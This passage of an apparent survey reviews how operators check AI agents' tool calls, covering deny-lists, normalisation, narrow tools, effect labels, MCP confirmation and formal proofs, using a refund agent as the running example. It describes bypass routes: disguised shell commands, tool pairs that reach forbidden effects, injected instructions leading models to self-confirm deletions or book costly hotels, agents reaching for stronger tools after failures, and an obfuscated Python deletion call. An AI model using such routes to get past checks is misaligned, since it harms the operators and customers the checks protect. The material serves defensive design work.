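A deny-list blocks commands that match a forbidden pattern and lets the rest through. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026, not the Yang who led the replay study) tested a deny-list of 50 patterns for well-known dangerous operations on two sets of agent actions, mostly shell commands and file or network operations. The list raised no false alarms, but it missed 88.4% of the actions it should have blocked in the set of 300 and 85.2% in the set of 630. Yang meant the list as a minimal baseline, so these figures don't show how a carefully maintained list would do.

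*Reachability, Not Observation* describes a test that suggests why such lists go stale. The test searched a trading application's source code, not shell commands. The application's AI component was not supposed to place orders, and the existing test searched the component's main file for forbidden names. One of those names, `place_order`, appeared nowhere in the application, and the list omitted the functions that actually placed and sold orders.

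The author planted eight holes in a copy of the code, and the list caught two. It missed, for example, a call through a different name and a call through a helper function in another file. A second check, which traced every function the AI component could reach, caught all eight. The author wrote the application, both checks and the holes, so this perfect score is weak evidence of how the tracing check would perform on other programs. When the author first tried it on a second application, it found only 3 of the 11 routes to dangerous functions, because that application used language features absent from the first. Tracing also needs the whole program in advance, and an agent's shell commands may call programs whose source code isn't available to the check.

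Lists of forbidden tools have a similar weakness, because an agent may be able to use the shell to produce the same effects as a forbidden tool. In the same paper's coding-agent session, which had 143 tools, the shell could reach five classes of effect by itself: writing files, starting processes, using the network, changing the code repository and reading secrets from the environment. The session shows the weakness for only the first four, because no tool other than the shell declared that it read secrets, which left no other tool to forbid.

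The other five classes, such as publishing something or messaging a person, needed a credential that the shell did not have. That missing credential protected them, rather than the list of forbidden tools. This evidence comes from a single author and one session that the agent classified itself, and it leaves out any permission settings that might have blocked individual calls.

An allowlist permits only what someone has approved, so a gap in the list usually causes an unnecessary refusal. Evaneos' *agent-callable* (2026), an allowlist tool for Claude Code, automatically approves listed commands and leaves the rest to the usual permission request. Evaneos built it because patterns that match the start of a command were too crude. For example, a pattern for `kubectl get`, which reads information from a computing cluster, fails to match the same command when an option comes before `get`.

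The tool therefore has separate rules for each program. For example, it lets the text editor `sed` change files only in approved directories. Its documentation also shows how to block the options that let the search program `find` delete files or start other programs. The tool applies the same rules to a command hidden inside `bash -c`.

In loops, pipes and other compound commands, the Evaneos tool checks only the names of the commands, not their arguments, because the variables' values aren't available in advance. If the shop put `issue-refund` on the list, the tool could approve a loop of refunds without checking their amounts. The tool allows `npm run` only for scripts with names such as `test` and `build`, but the project's configuration files determine what those scripts do. Evaneos recommends the tool as a convenience, not a security boundary, and gives no security guarantee.

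### Rewriting commands before checking them

One defence against disguised commands is normalisation, rewriting a command into a plainer form before comparing it with the rules. AgentTrust does this with nine kinds of text substitution. It fills in variables that the command defines, decodes some escaped characters and joins words that quotation marks have split, without running anything. It then checks the original and every rewritten version against 170 rules and keeps the most severe verdict, so an extra rewrite can add a warning but never remove one.

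The table compares AgentTrust with the 50-pattern list and with DeepSeek-V3, a language model that judged each action directly. "Missed" is the share of actions labelled for blocking that the system let through, with or without a warning. "False alarms" is the share of safe actions that the system did not simply allow.

| System | Missed, 300 cases | Missed, 630 cases | False alarms, 300 / 630 cases |
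|---|---|---|---|
| 50-pattern deny-list | 88.4% | 85.2% | 0% / 0% |
| AgentTrust without normalisation | 5.4% | 15.7% | Not reported |
| AgentTrust | 5.4% | 6.4% | 2.3% / 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 2.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% / 3.2% |
| AgentTrust plus DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 9.0% / 4.8% |

Normalisation made no difference on the smaller set, which has few disguised commands. On the larger set, where about 95 of the 630 cases are disguised, it reduced the number of missed dangerous actions from about 54 to 22 out of 344. This is the most useful result in the study, because the two versions of AgentTrust used the same rules and were tested on the same cases.

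The low miss rates are probably too optimistic, because when a case in the larger set exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the case in the test. Yang also labelled the cases alone, and reports AgentTrust's overall accuracy on this set as 96.7% in one place and 95.4% in another. With the language model added, the combined check caught nearly all the remaining dangerous actions, but it raised more false alarms and was no longer deterministic.

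Normalisation can only use what is in the text. AgentTrust unwraps one layer of encoding but can miss a command inside several layers. It can't distinguish an upload of a harmless file from an upload of a secret one, or a genuine package from an impostor with a plausible name. Rewriting the model's text also doesn't reveal a change that a wrapper makes later, or the contents of a configuration file that the command will load. A check on the system calls a running program makes would catch some of these effects, because by then the shell has finished interpreting the command.

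AgentTrust also allows any action that matches no rule or risk pattern, so it works like a large deny-list that is better at interpreting commands. Its owners can change this default to send unmatched actions to a person for review. They would need to do so for the 500-dollar rule, because a refund command with an unknown amount looks no more dangerous than one for 20 dollars.

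## Can a general-purpose tool be split into narrow ones, and what does that cost?

The owners of an agent can split a general-purpose tool if they can list in advance what the agent needs it for. This suits the refund agent, because customer support consists largely of a few repeated operations. After the split, the agent can no longer do anything the list leaves out. In a controlled comparison from 2026, agents with only narrow tools scored about 5 to 25 percentage points lower on office tasks than agents with a shell.

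### Splitting `run_python`

Suppose the shop has let its agent use `run_python` for a few months and has saved every program the agent wrote. The split then takes seven steps:

1. List the operations that the task needs. The shop reads the saved programs and notes what each one did. They looked up orders, worked out return deadlines, issued refunds, answered customers, closed tickets and added up monthly sales.
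2. Make each operation a tool. A program that looked up an order and then refunded it becomes two calls, so the check can stop the refund without stopping the lookup.
3. Give each argument a type and limits. An order number has to be a capital letter, a hyphen and four digits, so no order can have two spellings. A refund has to be between 0.01 and 500 dollars, with a reason from a short list.
4. Fix credentials and destinations where the model can't reach them. The payment credential stays on the server that runs the refund tool. The tool always pays the card that bought the order, so the call has no argument for the recipient and a manipulated model cannot supply one.
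5. Label each tool's effect, so that general rules such as "ask before doing anything irreversible" can apply to it.
6. Write the check, using the call and the shop's own records.
7. Decide what happens to requests that no tool covers. The agent can refuse them or pass them to a person. The shop should also count them, because a request that keeps coming back may deserve its own tool.

The table shows one possible result. The harness records which ticket is open, and the model cannot change that record.

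| Tool | Effect | Does a repeat change anything? | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return_deadline(delivery_date)` | Pure | No | Nothing |
| `get_order(order_id)` | Read | No | The order belongs to the customer on the open ticket |
| `sales_summary(product_id, month)` | Read | No | Nothing, since the tool returns only totals |
| `close_ticket(ticket_id)` | Write | No | This is the open ticket |
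| `hand_over(ticket_id, reason)` | Write | No | This is the open ticket |
| `send_reply(ticket_id, text)` | Destructive | Yes | This is the open ticket, and the tool looks up the address |
| `refund(order_id, amount, reason)` | Destructive | Yes | The order belongs to this customer, who has confirmed the refund, and the order's total stays within 500 dollars |

The check for the last row is short enough for someone at the shop to read:

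```
order = records.find(order_id)
if order is missing or order.customer != ticket.customer: refuse
if not confirmed(ticket, order_id, amount): refuse
if order.refunded + amount > 500: refuse
order.refunded = order.refunded + amount
allow
```

This check is still needed because the limits on arguments apply to each call separately. As with any running total, the last three lines have to run as one indivisible step. If the payment then fails, the tool has to subtract the amount from the total, or the customer loses part of the allowance.

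`send_reply` is the weakest tool in the table because the agent can write anything in the reply. The check controls who receives the reply but not what the agent promises in it. The shop could have the agent choose from templates instead, but the replies would be stiffer.

The shop also has to remove `run_python`, or at least take away its payment credential and network access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that mainstream agents across eight domains often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and did so more after a tool had temporarily failed. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little after such failures. If `refund` times out and `run_python` is still available, the agent may well retry the payment from a program.

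### Effect labels and the rules they imply

The labels in the table follow the scheme of Kovalenko and Redchych, who attach a rule of conduct to each:

- A pure tool computes its result from its arguments alone. The agent shouldn't call it for a value it already has.
- A read tool looks at the state of the system without changing it. The agent shouldn't repeat the call unless something has changed in between.
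- A write tool makes a change that somebody can correct later. The agent should first read what it is about to change.
- A destructive tool does something irreversible, such as deleting data, contacting other people or moving money. The agent should propose the action and wait for the user to confirm it.

The boundary between "write" and "destructive" depends on the consequences. Sending an email only adds an item to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipient may already have read it. Applied strictly, the rule would make the support agent ask before every reply to a customer, so the shop exempts `send_reply`.

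A separate flag records whether a tool is idempotent, meaning calling it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as calling it once. Cancelling an order is destructive but idempotent, while refunding 120 dollars is not idempotent because a repeat pays another 120. Such repeats seem to be common. Kovalenko and Redchych cite work by Li (2026) in which leading agents repeated a write in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

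A standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number that lets the payment service recognise a resent request. According to the same summary of Li's work, such keys reduced repeated writes from 28% to 4%, presumably in a different set of episodes. If the refund tool attached the same key each time it resent a request, a timeout would no longer turn a $120 refund into $240.

The third part of the scheme is the footprint. For `refund`, it would include reading and writing `refund_total:{order_id}`. For `sales_summary`, it would include reading `order:*`, where the asterisk stands for every order.

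Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office called EffectWorld to test agents against these labels. A program replays an agent's calls and flags a run if the agent took a destructive action without confirmation, repeated a non-idempotent write, or changed something it had not read. No language model judges the result. The office has 18 tools for contacts, calendar, mail and tasks. A simulated online shop with 17 other tools, including one for refunds, tests whether good behavior carries over to tools new to the model.

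Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 53% of 498 office tasks and made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls. The first fine-tuned version solved 99% and made no such calls. But in 547 shop tasks, the original model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls, while the first two fine-tuned versions made 37 and 24. When the task was to buy something, the fine-tuned versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 cases. Three other small models showed the same pattern, with unconfirmed calls rising after training from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39.

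The models had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before any irreversible action. They had not seen the labels, so the researchers trained another version with the labels in the tools' descriptions and some of the tools renamed. It made 19 unconfirmed calls instead of 24, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, and larger models may generalise better. Still, the results are a good reason to put the labels in the check. A check that refuses every unconfirmed destructive call applies to a new tool as soon as somebody labels it, whatever its name. The check also needs a reliable sign of confirmation. Deciding whether "sure, whatever" means yes takes interpretation, so the shop could show the customer a button with the order and the amount, and have the harness record the click.

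All of this assumes that the labels are true, which the owners have to establish separately.

### What checks on narrow tools have achieved

A narrow tool can still carry out a forbidden action if nobody checks its calls. *Reason Less, Verify More* studied this with an airline's support agent in τ²-bench, a test in which a language model plays the customer. The agent's tools are narrow, but some enforce few rules. For example, `cancel_reservation` can cancel any existing reservation, even if the airline's policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

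The researchers added four checks, each a short Python function. They cover cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent has not read. When a check refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and can then try something else.

Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds and 15 attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent solved on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Of the 31 additional successes in the main test, 25 came from tasks where a check had refused something.

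In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The cancellation check reads the booking instead of relying on what the customer says. The agent with the checks solved the task in all 16 attempts across several setups, and agents without them solved it at most once in 16.

The four checks were far from equally good. The researchers compared each refusal with the benchmark's reference solution:

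| Check | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The cancellation check was also the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage check was just as deterministic but almost always wrong. After a refusal, the agent may not find a permitted way to finish. In one task, the same check kept blocking the agent, and all five attempts failed.

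If one of these checks crashes, the harness logs the error and lets the call through, which engineers call failing open. This keeps bugs in the checks from blocking legitimate calls, which is reasonable in a study of success rates, but the guarantee then holds only when the check runs without an error. If an order's record lacked its refund total and the shop's check crashed on it, the agent could refund 500 dollars on that order repeatedly. For payments, the check should fail closed, which means the harness refuses the call if the check crashes.

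The evidence that the checks raise success rates comes from one airline benchmark, and the researchers wrote the checks for the same tasks they tested. They also didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test. In a retail version whose tools already enforce many of the rules, the checks brought no gain (40 successes in 64 attempts without them and 37 with them). The shop could therefore also build the 500-dollar limit into the refund tool.

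Typed arguments alone do less. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave a model the same tools, with the same information about them, in three forms: a prose description, a formal schema, and a schema with detailed error messages. With a schema, the average number of malformed calls per run fell from 5.39 to 3.72. Well-formed but unhelpful calls rose from 0.93 to 3.03, perhaps because more calls were valid enough to count as unhelpful. The detailed error messages changed neither figure.

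The model solved no task in any of the three forms. It had only 0.5 billion parameters and the test had eight tasks, so the study provides little evidence about current agents. It does illustrate that a schema can't ensure a valid call is the right one. For example, `refund("A-1043", 120)` is valid even if the customer was asking about a different order.

### How a split can fail

Some tools take narrow arguments but still run arbitrary code. Sigdel and Baral's test environment, for instance, has a tool `apply_patch` that edits a file and a tool `run_tests` that runs selected tests. An agent with both could write any program into a test file and run it. The two tools together would let it run the same code as `run_python`, but the call to `run_tests` would contain only the name of a test.

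A file that the agent can edit is not trusted state, so a check can't rely on it to predict what a tool call will do. Write-protecting the tests doesn't help much, because they run the code that a coding agent is there to change. Restricting the arguments to `run_tests` therefore can't make it safe, and the agent's owners have to confine the program that `run_tests` starts.

A tool that accepts a database query, a spreadsheet formula or a template can have the same problem, since each of these is written in a small programming language. If the shop had written `sales_summary(query)` instead of a tool that takes a product and a month, it would have given the agent a general-purpose tool again. So the owners should check whether each tool treats any argument, or any file the agent can edit, as instructions.

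Tools that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. Suppose the shop adds `split_order(order_id)`, which divides an order into two shipments with their own order numbers. The tool moves no money, but each new order starts with a refund total of zero, so the agent can now refund 500 dollars on each. The running total works as written, but it is kept per order, so the shop has to attach the limit to the original payment instead.

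Footprints can help to find such pairs. Let Wᵢ be the resources that tool i can write, and Tⱼ the resources that tool j's code or its check trusts. The owners should examine every pair for which

Wᵢ ∩ Tⱼ ≠ ∅

This comparison would flag `split_order` with `refund`, and `apply_patch` with `run_tests`. It would also flag `refund` with itself, because each refund changes the total that the next check reads. That overlap is harmless, since a refund can only raise the total, so the comparison only lists pairs for a person to review.

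It misses combinations in which the model carries information from one tool to another. Suppose `get_order` could read any order and `send_reply` could write to any address. A customer might then persuade the agent to look up a neighbour's order and send the customer the details. Neither tool writes anything that the other reads, because the details pass through the model's context. The table's rules prevent this by restricting both tools to the open ticket. In a larger set of tools, the owners also have to check each tool that reads private data in combination with each tool that sends something out.

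### Do narrow tools make agents worse?

Many developers have done the opposite and replaced narrow tools with a shell. The best-known example may be d0, an agent that answers employees' questions about business data at the software company Vercel. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, published in December 2025, describes replacing most of d0's 17 tools with a shell. The success rate rose from 80% to 100%, the average time per question fell from 275 to 77 seconds, and the agent used 37% fewer tokens.

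The test had five questions. The old version answered four and the new one all five, so the success rate improved because of a single question. The time savings are more convincing, though one very slow question accounted for much of the difference. Vercel adds that the change worked only because the files describing its data were already well organised.

The case is also weaker evidence against narrow tools than it first appears. Judging by their names, most of the old tools (such as `GenerateAnalysisPlan`, `ClarifyIntent` and `ExplainResults`) directed how the model worked rather than limiting what it could affect. `ExecuteSQL`, which ran database queries, appears in the code of both versions. The new shell runs in a sandbox, and according to Vercel's announcement of a talk about d0, the agent reaches the data warehouse through a read-only schema. A bad query can give a wrong answer or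 expose data, but it shouldn't be able to change any. A refund agent has no such protection when it pays out money.

*How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (Schmid, 2026) reports a similar experience with coding. Schmid rebuilt a harness with only a shell and an image viewer, then compared a shell-centred setup with one that had separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files. The shell-centred setup did as well or better, but Schmid gives no scores, number of tasks or model names, so the size of any advantage is unknown. Schmid still expects the harness to control file paths, network access and destructive actions. These are harder to check when the agent uses a shell.

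A test by Goyal, head of the evaluation company Braintrust, initially suggested the opposite. In Vercel's *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, from January 2026, agents answered questions about a collection of proposed code changes and software bug reports. An agent with a database query tool got 100% right, an agent with simple tools for searching and reading files got 63%, and an agent with a shell got 53%. Faults in the shell tool and wrong reference answers caused some of this gap, which narrowed considerably once the developers fixed them. An agent with both the shell and the database then did best, but used about twice as many tokens as the agent with only the database. A query tool is fairly general, so this result mainly supports matching the tool to the data.

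### A controlled comparison

Much better evidence comes from *Is Bash All You Need?* by Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft. They kept the model, the task and the basic instructions the same and changed the tools. They used two sets of tasks. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks in a simulated software company with several services and simulated coworkers, and APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. The table gives the average scores for two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

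| Tools | TheAgentCompany (Opus / GPT) | APEX-Agents (Opus / GPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools only | 44.9% / 45.3% | 41.1% / 39.8% |
| Programs that can only call the narrow tools | 52.9% / 45.1% | 40.1% / 37.8% |
| Narrow tools and a shell | 67.2% / 66.3% | 47.2% / 45.5% |
| Shell only | 69.4% / 67.1% | 48.5% / 44.6% |

Agents with only the shell scored 22 to 25 points higher than agents with only the narrow tools in the simulated company, and 5 to 7 points higher in the professional tasks. They also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. Agents with both did about as well as agents with only the shell, so the narrow tools lowered scores only when they replaced the shell.

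One likely reason is that a shell lets an agent combine many steps. About 94% of the shell calls in the simulated company, and 97% in the professional tasks, used pipes, loops or other ways to combine or structure commands. These constructions also defeat checks on a command's text, so the flexibility that helps the agent is the main reason its calls are hard to check.

The design in the second row of the table is an attempt to have both. The model writes a program that can affect the outside world only by calling the narrow tools, so the harness can still check each call. This used fewer tokens than calling the tools one at a time, but it improved the score in only one of the four comparisons. Mak and colleagues recommend this design where security or compliance rules require a fixed set of tools, and recommend the shell where the owners can isolate whatever it runs.

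The study measured task completion, cost and time, but not whether agents followed a policy. An agent that refunded 600 dollars against policy to satisfy a customer could get full marks on such a test, unless the grader happened to check for the violation. The researchers also wrote the 60 narrow tools for the simulated company themselves, and a better set might have scored higher.

### Missing tools, too many tools and tools of the wrong size

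Narrow tools limit agents partly because they leave out operations that their designers didn't anticipate. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared agents with narrow tools, a browser or a command line on three business platforms. On ServiceNow, which companies use to manage internal requests, agents with narrow tools solved only 11.5% to 18.5% of the tasks despite having 83 tools, because many tasks needed something that none of the tools could do. Even on tasks the tools covered, these agents did worse because the tools restricted which fields they could set and how they could search.

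The narrow tools came closest to the alternatives on ERPNext, a business management system with only seven tools. These tools could create, read, update or delete any type of document. A check can read which document and fields a call specifies, so the tools are less opaque than a shell. But if saving a certain type of document triggers a payment, the rule has to account for that.

Agents with a large set of tools can do worse because they have to search for the right ones. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), agents that had to search for task-specific tools scored 8.4 points lower on average than agents given exactly the tools they needed, though they still did better than agents with a browser. Some of these tasks came from TheAgentCompany, where the shell later beat narrow tools by a wide margin. Whether narrow tools seem to help therefore depends partly on which general-purpose tool they replace.

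*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested how finely to divide a fixed set of operations into tools. It offered the same functions, such as those of a smart home, as eight to ten tools, four, two or one. Nine small models that run on local hardware attempted 81 scenarios. Task completion was highest with four tools, 16.4% better than with eight to ten and 33.6% better than with one. When there was only one tool, the models never called it in 28.2% of the runs. Larger models may be less sensitive to the number of tools, but the result suggests that the shop shouldn't assume that more tools are better.

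The number of tools affects the check less than it affects the model. The shop could merge `get_order` and `refund` into one tool, `order(action, order_id, amount)`, where `action` must be "look up" or "refund". The check would read the action and apply the same rules as before. The merged tool would stay transparent for the 500-dollar rule, because its arguments would still determine what it does. The shop can divide the tools in whatever way its model handles best, as long as no argument is a program.

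### Where the trade-off falls for the refund agent

The more predictable the work, the less usefulness the shop gives up. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, such as coding assistants, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for them. In the comparison by Mak and colleagues, the largest losses came from varied work across several services. A refund agent is closer to the airline agent in *Reason Less, Verify More*, which had narrow tools from the start and succeeded more often when the researchers added checks.

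The shop's sales analysis is less predictable. `sales_summary` answers one kind of question, and a manager who wants to know whether blenders break more often in winter will need something else. The shop could give that work to a separate agent that keeps `run_python` but has no payment credential, no network access and only a copy of the sales records without customers' names. Payments would still go through `refund`, where the check needs the amount. The refund rule would then depend on `run_python` staying confined.

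## How do we know that a tool does only what it declares?

A tool's code may do more than its interface shows, so the best evidence comes from analysing the code and then confirming that the same code is running. This works for some open tools. With a closed or remote tool, the agent's owners have to trust the tool's developer or limit the tool from outside.

The shop's refund tool, for example, could repeat a payment or send a message to a fraud-screening firm, and no check on its arguments would detect it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of the field by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), describes such checks as "blind to hidden side effects".

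The declaration usually comes from the tool's developer, who knows the code but may describe it carelessly or dishonestly, or fail to update the declaration when the code changes. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called `write_file` whose description mentions only writing a file, but whose code also reports the size of each file to a metrics service. The agent's operator can write the declaration instead. An operator has no motive to mislead its own check, but often knows the tool only from the developer's documentation. The declaration can also be derived from the code, which avoids relying on anyone's word but works only if the code is available and the analysis misses nothing.

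### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol's advisory labels include `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`, and the protocol treats an unlabelled tool as destructive. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, quote the specification's rule that software that connects to a server must not rely on the server's labels unless it trusts that server.

An untrusted label can still be useful if it makes the check stricter. If the shop believes a false "destructive" label, it asks a customer one unnecessary question, whereas believing a false "read-only" label may lose it money. The shop can therefore accept a "destructive" label from anyone, but should want evidence for a "read-only" one.

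The specification also recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't specify which program must request approval. The host, the application that runs the agent, can request it before forwarding the call. The server that offers the tool can also send a question for the host to show the user, but some hosts can't show it.

### How many destructive tools wait for a person

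Yao and colleagues measured what servers and hosts do in practice. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the protocol's official registry, taking the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A program found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. Two language models then read the code of 366 flagged tools, and a third settled their disagreements. The models classified 269 as destructive.

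The researchers sorted these by what the server does before the tool acts, and weighted the results to estimate shares for the whole registry:

| Confirmation by the server | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| None, and no destructive label | 70% |
| A destructive label only | 20% |
| A confirmation that the model can give itself | 8.9% |
| A question to the user, but the tool runs anyway if the host can't show it | 0.2% |
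| Refusal unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

About 99% of destructive tools can therefore run without a human answer if the host doesn't ask for one. The split between the first two rows is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 43% to 88% for the first, but their total of 90% is more certain (82% to 95%). The program that flagged tools missed 83% of the destructive ones in the 40 repositories that the researchers checked in full, so the estimates rely heavily on those 40. Two people who relabelled 60 tools agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58, but judged five of the supposedly destructive actions reversible or harmless.

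Even when servers ask the user for confirmation, the question can often be bypassed. Of 168 tools that ask by default, 130 still run if the host can't show the question. Thirty of these proceed without confirmation, and 100 accept an argument such as `confirm=true`, which the model can set. In a test with low-cost models, Yao and colleagues hid an instruction in a tool's output telling the agent to delete an extra note. When the instruction didn't mention the confirmation argument, the models still supplied it in 127 of 169 attempts. The shop's check should therefore never accept an argument from the model as confirmation.

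Hosts rarely make up for this. Of 41 popular open-source hosts and toolkits for building agents, 32 have no approval step by default, and labeling a tool as destructive made no difference in 39. When the researchers paired the 269 tools with the 25 complete applications among these hosts, 60.7% of the pairs enforced no human approval. These results reflect default settings, which operators can change, and the 60.7% is a share of pairs, not of actual tool calls.

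If every host asked before using any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining cases are destructive tools with a harmless label, the survey's closest measure of false declarations. Across all hosts, the share is at least 10.6%, counting the tools that the program missed. Asking about every tool without such a label would also mean many more questions for users. Among flagged tools that turned out not to be destructive, the share that trigger a question in the applications would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

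### Effect classes from the operator

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, let the operator label the tools. Their monitor, FORGE, checks each call against rules in Datalog, a logic language developed for databases. In one of their policies, the operator gives every consequential tool an effect class, such as deletion, cancellation, credential modification or resource creation. These classes describe the kind of action, whereas Kovalenko and Redchych's four labels mainly describe whether someone can undo it. The central rule is:

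deny the call if its tool has effect class k and the user did not ask for k

Only the user's original request counts as consent, so text on a web page can't supply it. Another rule covers the target, since a user who asks to delete one file has not agreed to delete another. If the user asks to delete the largest file, the monitor identifies that file from the file listing and compares it with the one in the call.

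The guarantee depends on the tools' class labels. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the facts supplied to the monitor are faithful, and a wrong or missing class breaks this assumption. If a tool has no class, the rule above never applies to it, so its calls go through unless another rule or the monitor's default stops them. The shop can close this gap by refusing any tool that has no class.

The researchers tested the policy on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain hidden instructions. The agent used GPT-4o, an older model, and received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool outputs. With only the reminder, 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Adding the policy reduced this to 0.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. The attackers in this benchmark control what the tools return, not the tools' code, so the test doesn't show what happens when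 a label is false.

It does show that a correct class can be too coarse. In three runs without the reminder, a user asked for a hotel on certain dates below a certain price, but the agent followed a hidden instruction to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for those dates. The user had asked for a reservation, and the policy had no rule about price.

### Declarations derived from the code

Adam and colleagues, who work at Brown University, derive the declaration from the tool's code. Their system works in four steps:

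1. A program traces how data moves through the tool's code and finds the calls that can touch files or the network. It doesn't run the tool or use a language model. The result is a short summary, which for `write_file` shows that the file's content can affect both a file and a network message.
2. The summary is often too broad. The analysis can't know which path an agent will supply, so it has to assume that `write_file` can write anywhere. The developer therefore wraps each file or network operation in a small sandbox, which receives limits for the current call and makes the operation fail if it would exceed them.
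3. A second analysis confirms that every such operation is inside a sandbox and that the tool's code can't change the limits. The system needs the developer's work, but it doesn't have to trust it.
4. When the agent calls the tool, the application compares the summary with its policy. It then allows the call, refuses it, or allows it with limits, such as writing only in the project's folder.

For the refund tool, the summary would show that the code sends data over the network. The shop could limit the tool to the payment company's domain, which would block the message to a separate fraud-screening firm. But the prototype can't distinguish requests within a domain, so it couldn't tell a refund of 120 dollars from one of 5,000 dollars. The summary also lists kinds of effects, not how often they happen, so it wouldn't show a second payment after a timeout. Someone at the shop still has to read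 and test the code that turns `amount` into a payment.

The prototype handles tools written in Rust. The researchers tested it on a real server of coding tools, in three scenarios. Each scenario had a version with only intended effects and one with an unwanted effect: a credentials file in the wrong folder, hidden usage reports from a proprietary project, or an upload of a secret key to GitHub. They recorded the agent's sessions without protection, then replayed them under each of four setups.

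| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The results come from six cases that the system's designers chose, so they show that the parts can work together, but not how often the parts would fail. The researchers also assumed a correct policy for every call. In the GitHub scenario, for instance, the policy already accounted for whether the file contained a secret.

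This method can't cover many tools. If a developer keeps the code closed, nobody else can run the analysis. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the application needs proof that the server is running the analysed code. The design gets that proof from special hardware, which the prototype doesn't include. When a tool calls a shell, a database or a web service, the analysis stops at that call and has to assume the worst case.

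Python and JavaScript are also much harder to analyse without missing anything, so Adam and colleagues expect more refusals of legitimate calls in those languages. This is a serious restriction, because at least 60% of the repositories in the registry that Yao and colleagues sampled are written in Python, JavaScript or the related language TypeScript.

### A containment proof for skills

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) aims for a machine-checkable proof. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of task, and its manifest lists the capabilities the skill needs. Metere grades skills as unverified, declared, tested or formal. If a skill is graded formal, the harness stops asking a person for approval before irreversible calls that the manifest covers, so a mistaken proof would remove a human check.

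Let E(p) be the effects that script p can have in any run, Ê(p) the set that an analyser computes, and D the effects that the manifest allows. The proof for the scripts is

E(p) ⊆ Ê(p) ⊆ D

The first inclusion holds if the analyser is sound, meaning that it never misses a possible effect. A program can check the second by comparing the two sets. The analyser works on summaries instead of actual values, using a pattern for a file path and a range for a number, and it goes through each loop repeatedly until the summaries stop changing.

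The harness refuses any call by the agent that needs a capability outside the manifest, whatever the model proposes. Since all effects come from either scripts or the agent's calls, the whole session stays within D. Another layer searches for sessions in which something changes without a matching approved entry in the log.

The argument proves slightly less than Metere claims. The paper defines containment so that a skill violates it even if the agent only requests an undeclared capability and the harness refuses. No harness can prevent such a request, so the argument supports only the claim that no undeclared effect happens, which is what the shop needs. That claim covers only kinds of capability, so a skill that may issue refunds could refund 5,000 dollars without violating containment.

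Metere also writes that E(p) is "finite, computable" for mainstream scripting languages, and that existing analysers already produce it. Taken literally, this is false, because a script that writes to whatever path its user supplies has no finite list of possible effects, and by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every script whether it ever contacts the network.

An analyser can always fall back on assuming that a script may have every effect. Metere's rules do this when a script runs code it generates at run time or starts another program that nobody has analysed. A skill whose manifest declares only some effects then fails the proof. The practical value of the analysis depends on how many useful scripts get a narrower result. Metere argues that the constructs that trigger this fallback are rare in well-curated skills, but the paper works through only one skill.

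The released software is also weaker than the theorem. Its scanner searches the text of scripts for patterns, so it has the same problems as command filters. For example, the Python code `getattr(os, "rem" + "ove")(path)` deletes a file without containing the word "remove" or any of the constructs, such as `eval`, that Metere lists as triggering the "every effect" result. It is unclear whether the scanner catches this code. The software passes its own 53 tests, but there seems to be no independent evaluation.

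The search through possible sessions has a similar gap. Metere sets the usual session length at about 100 calls, but the released version tries every sequence, which the paper describes as practical for up to 8 calls. With three capabilities and 100 calls, it would have to try 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10⁶⁰.

### When the code changes and the declaration does not

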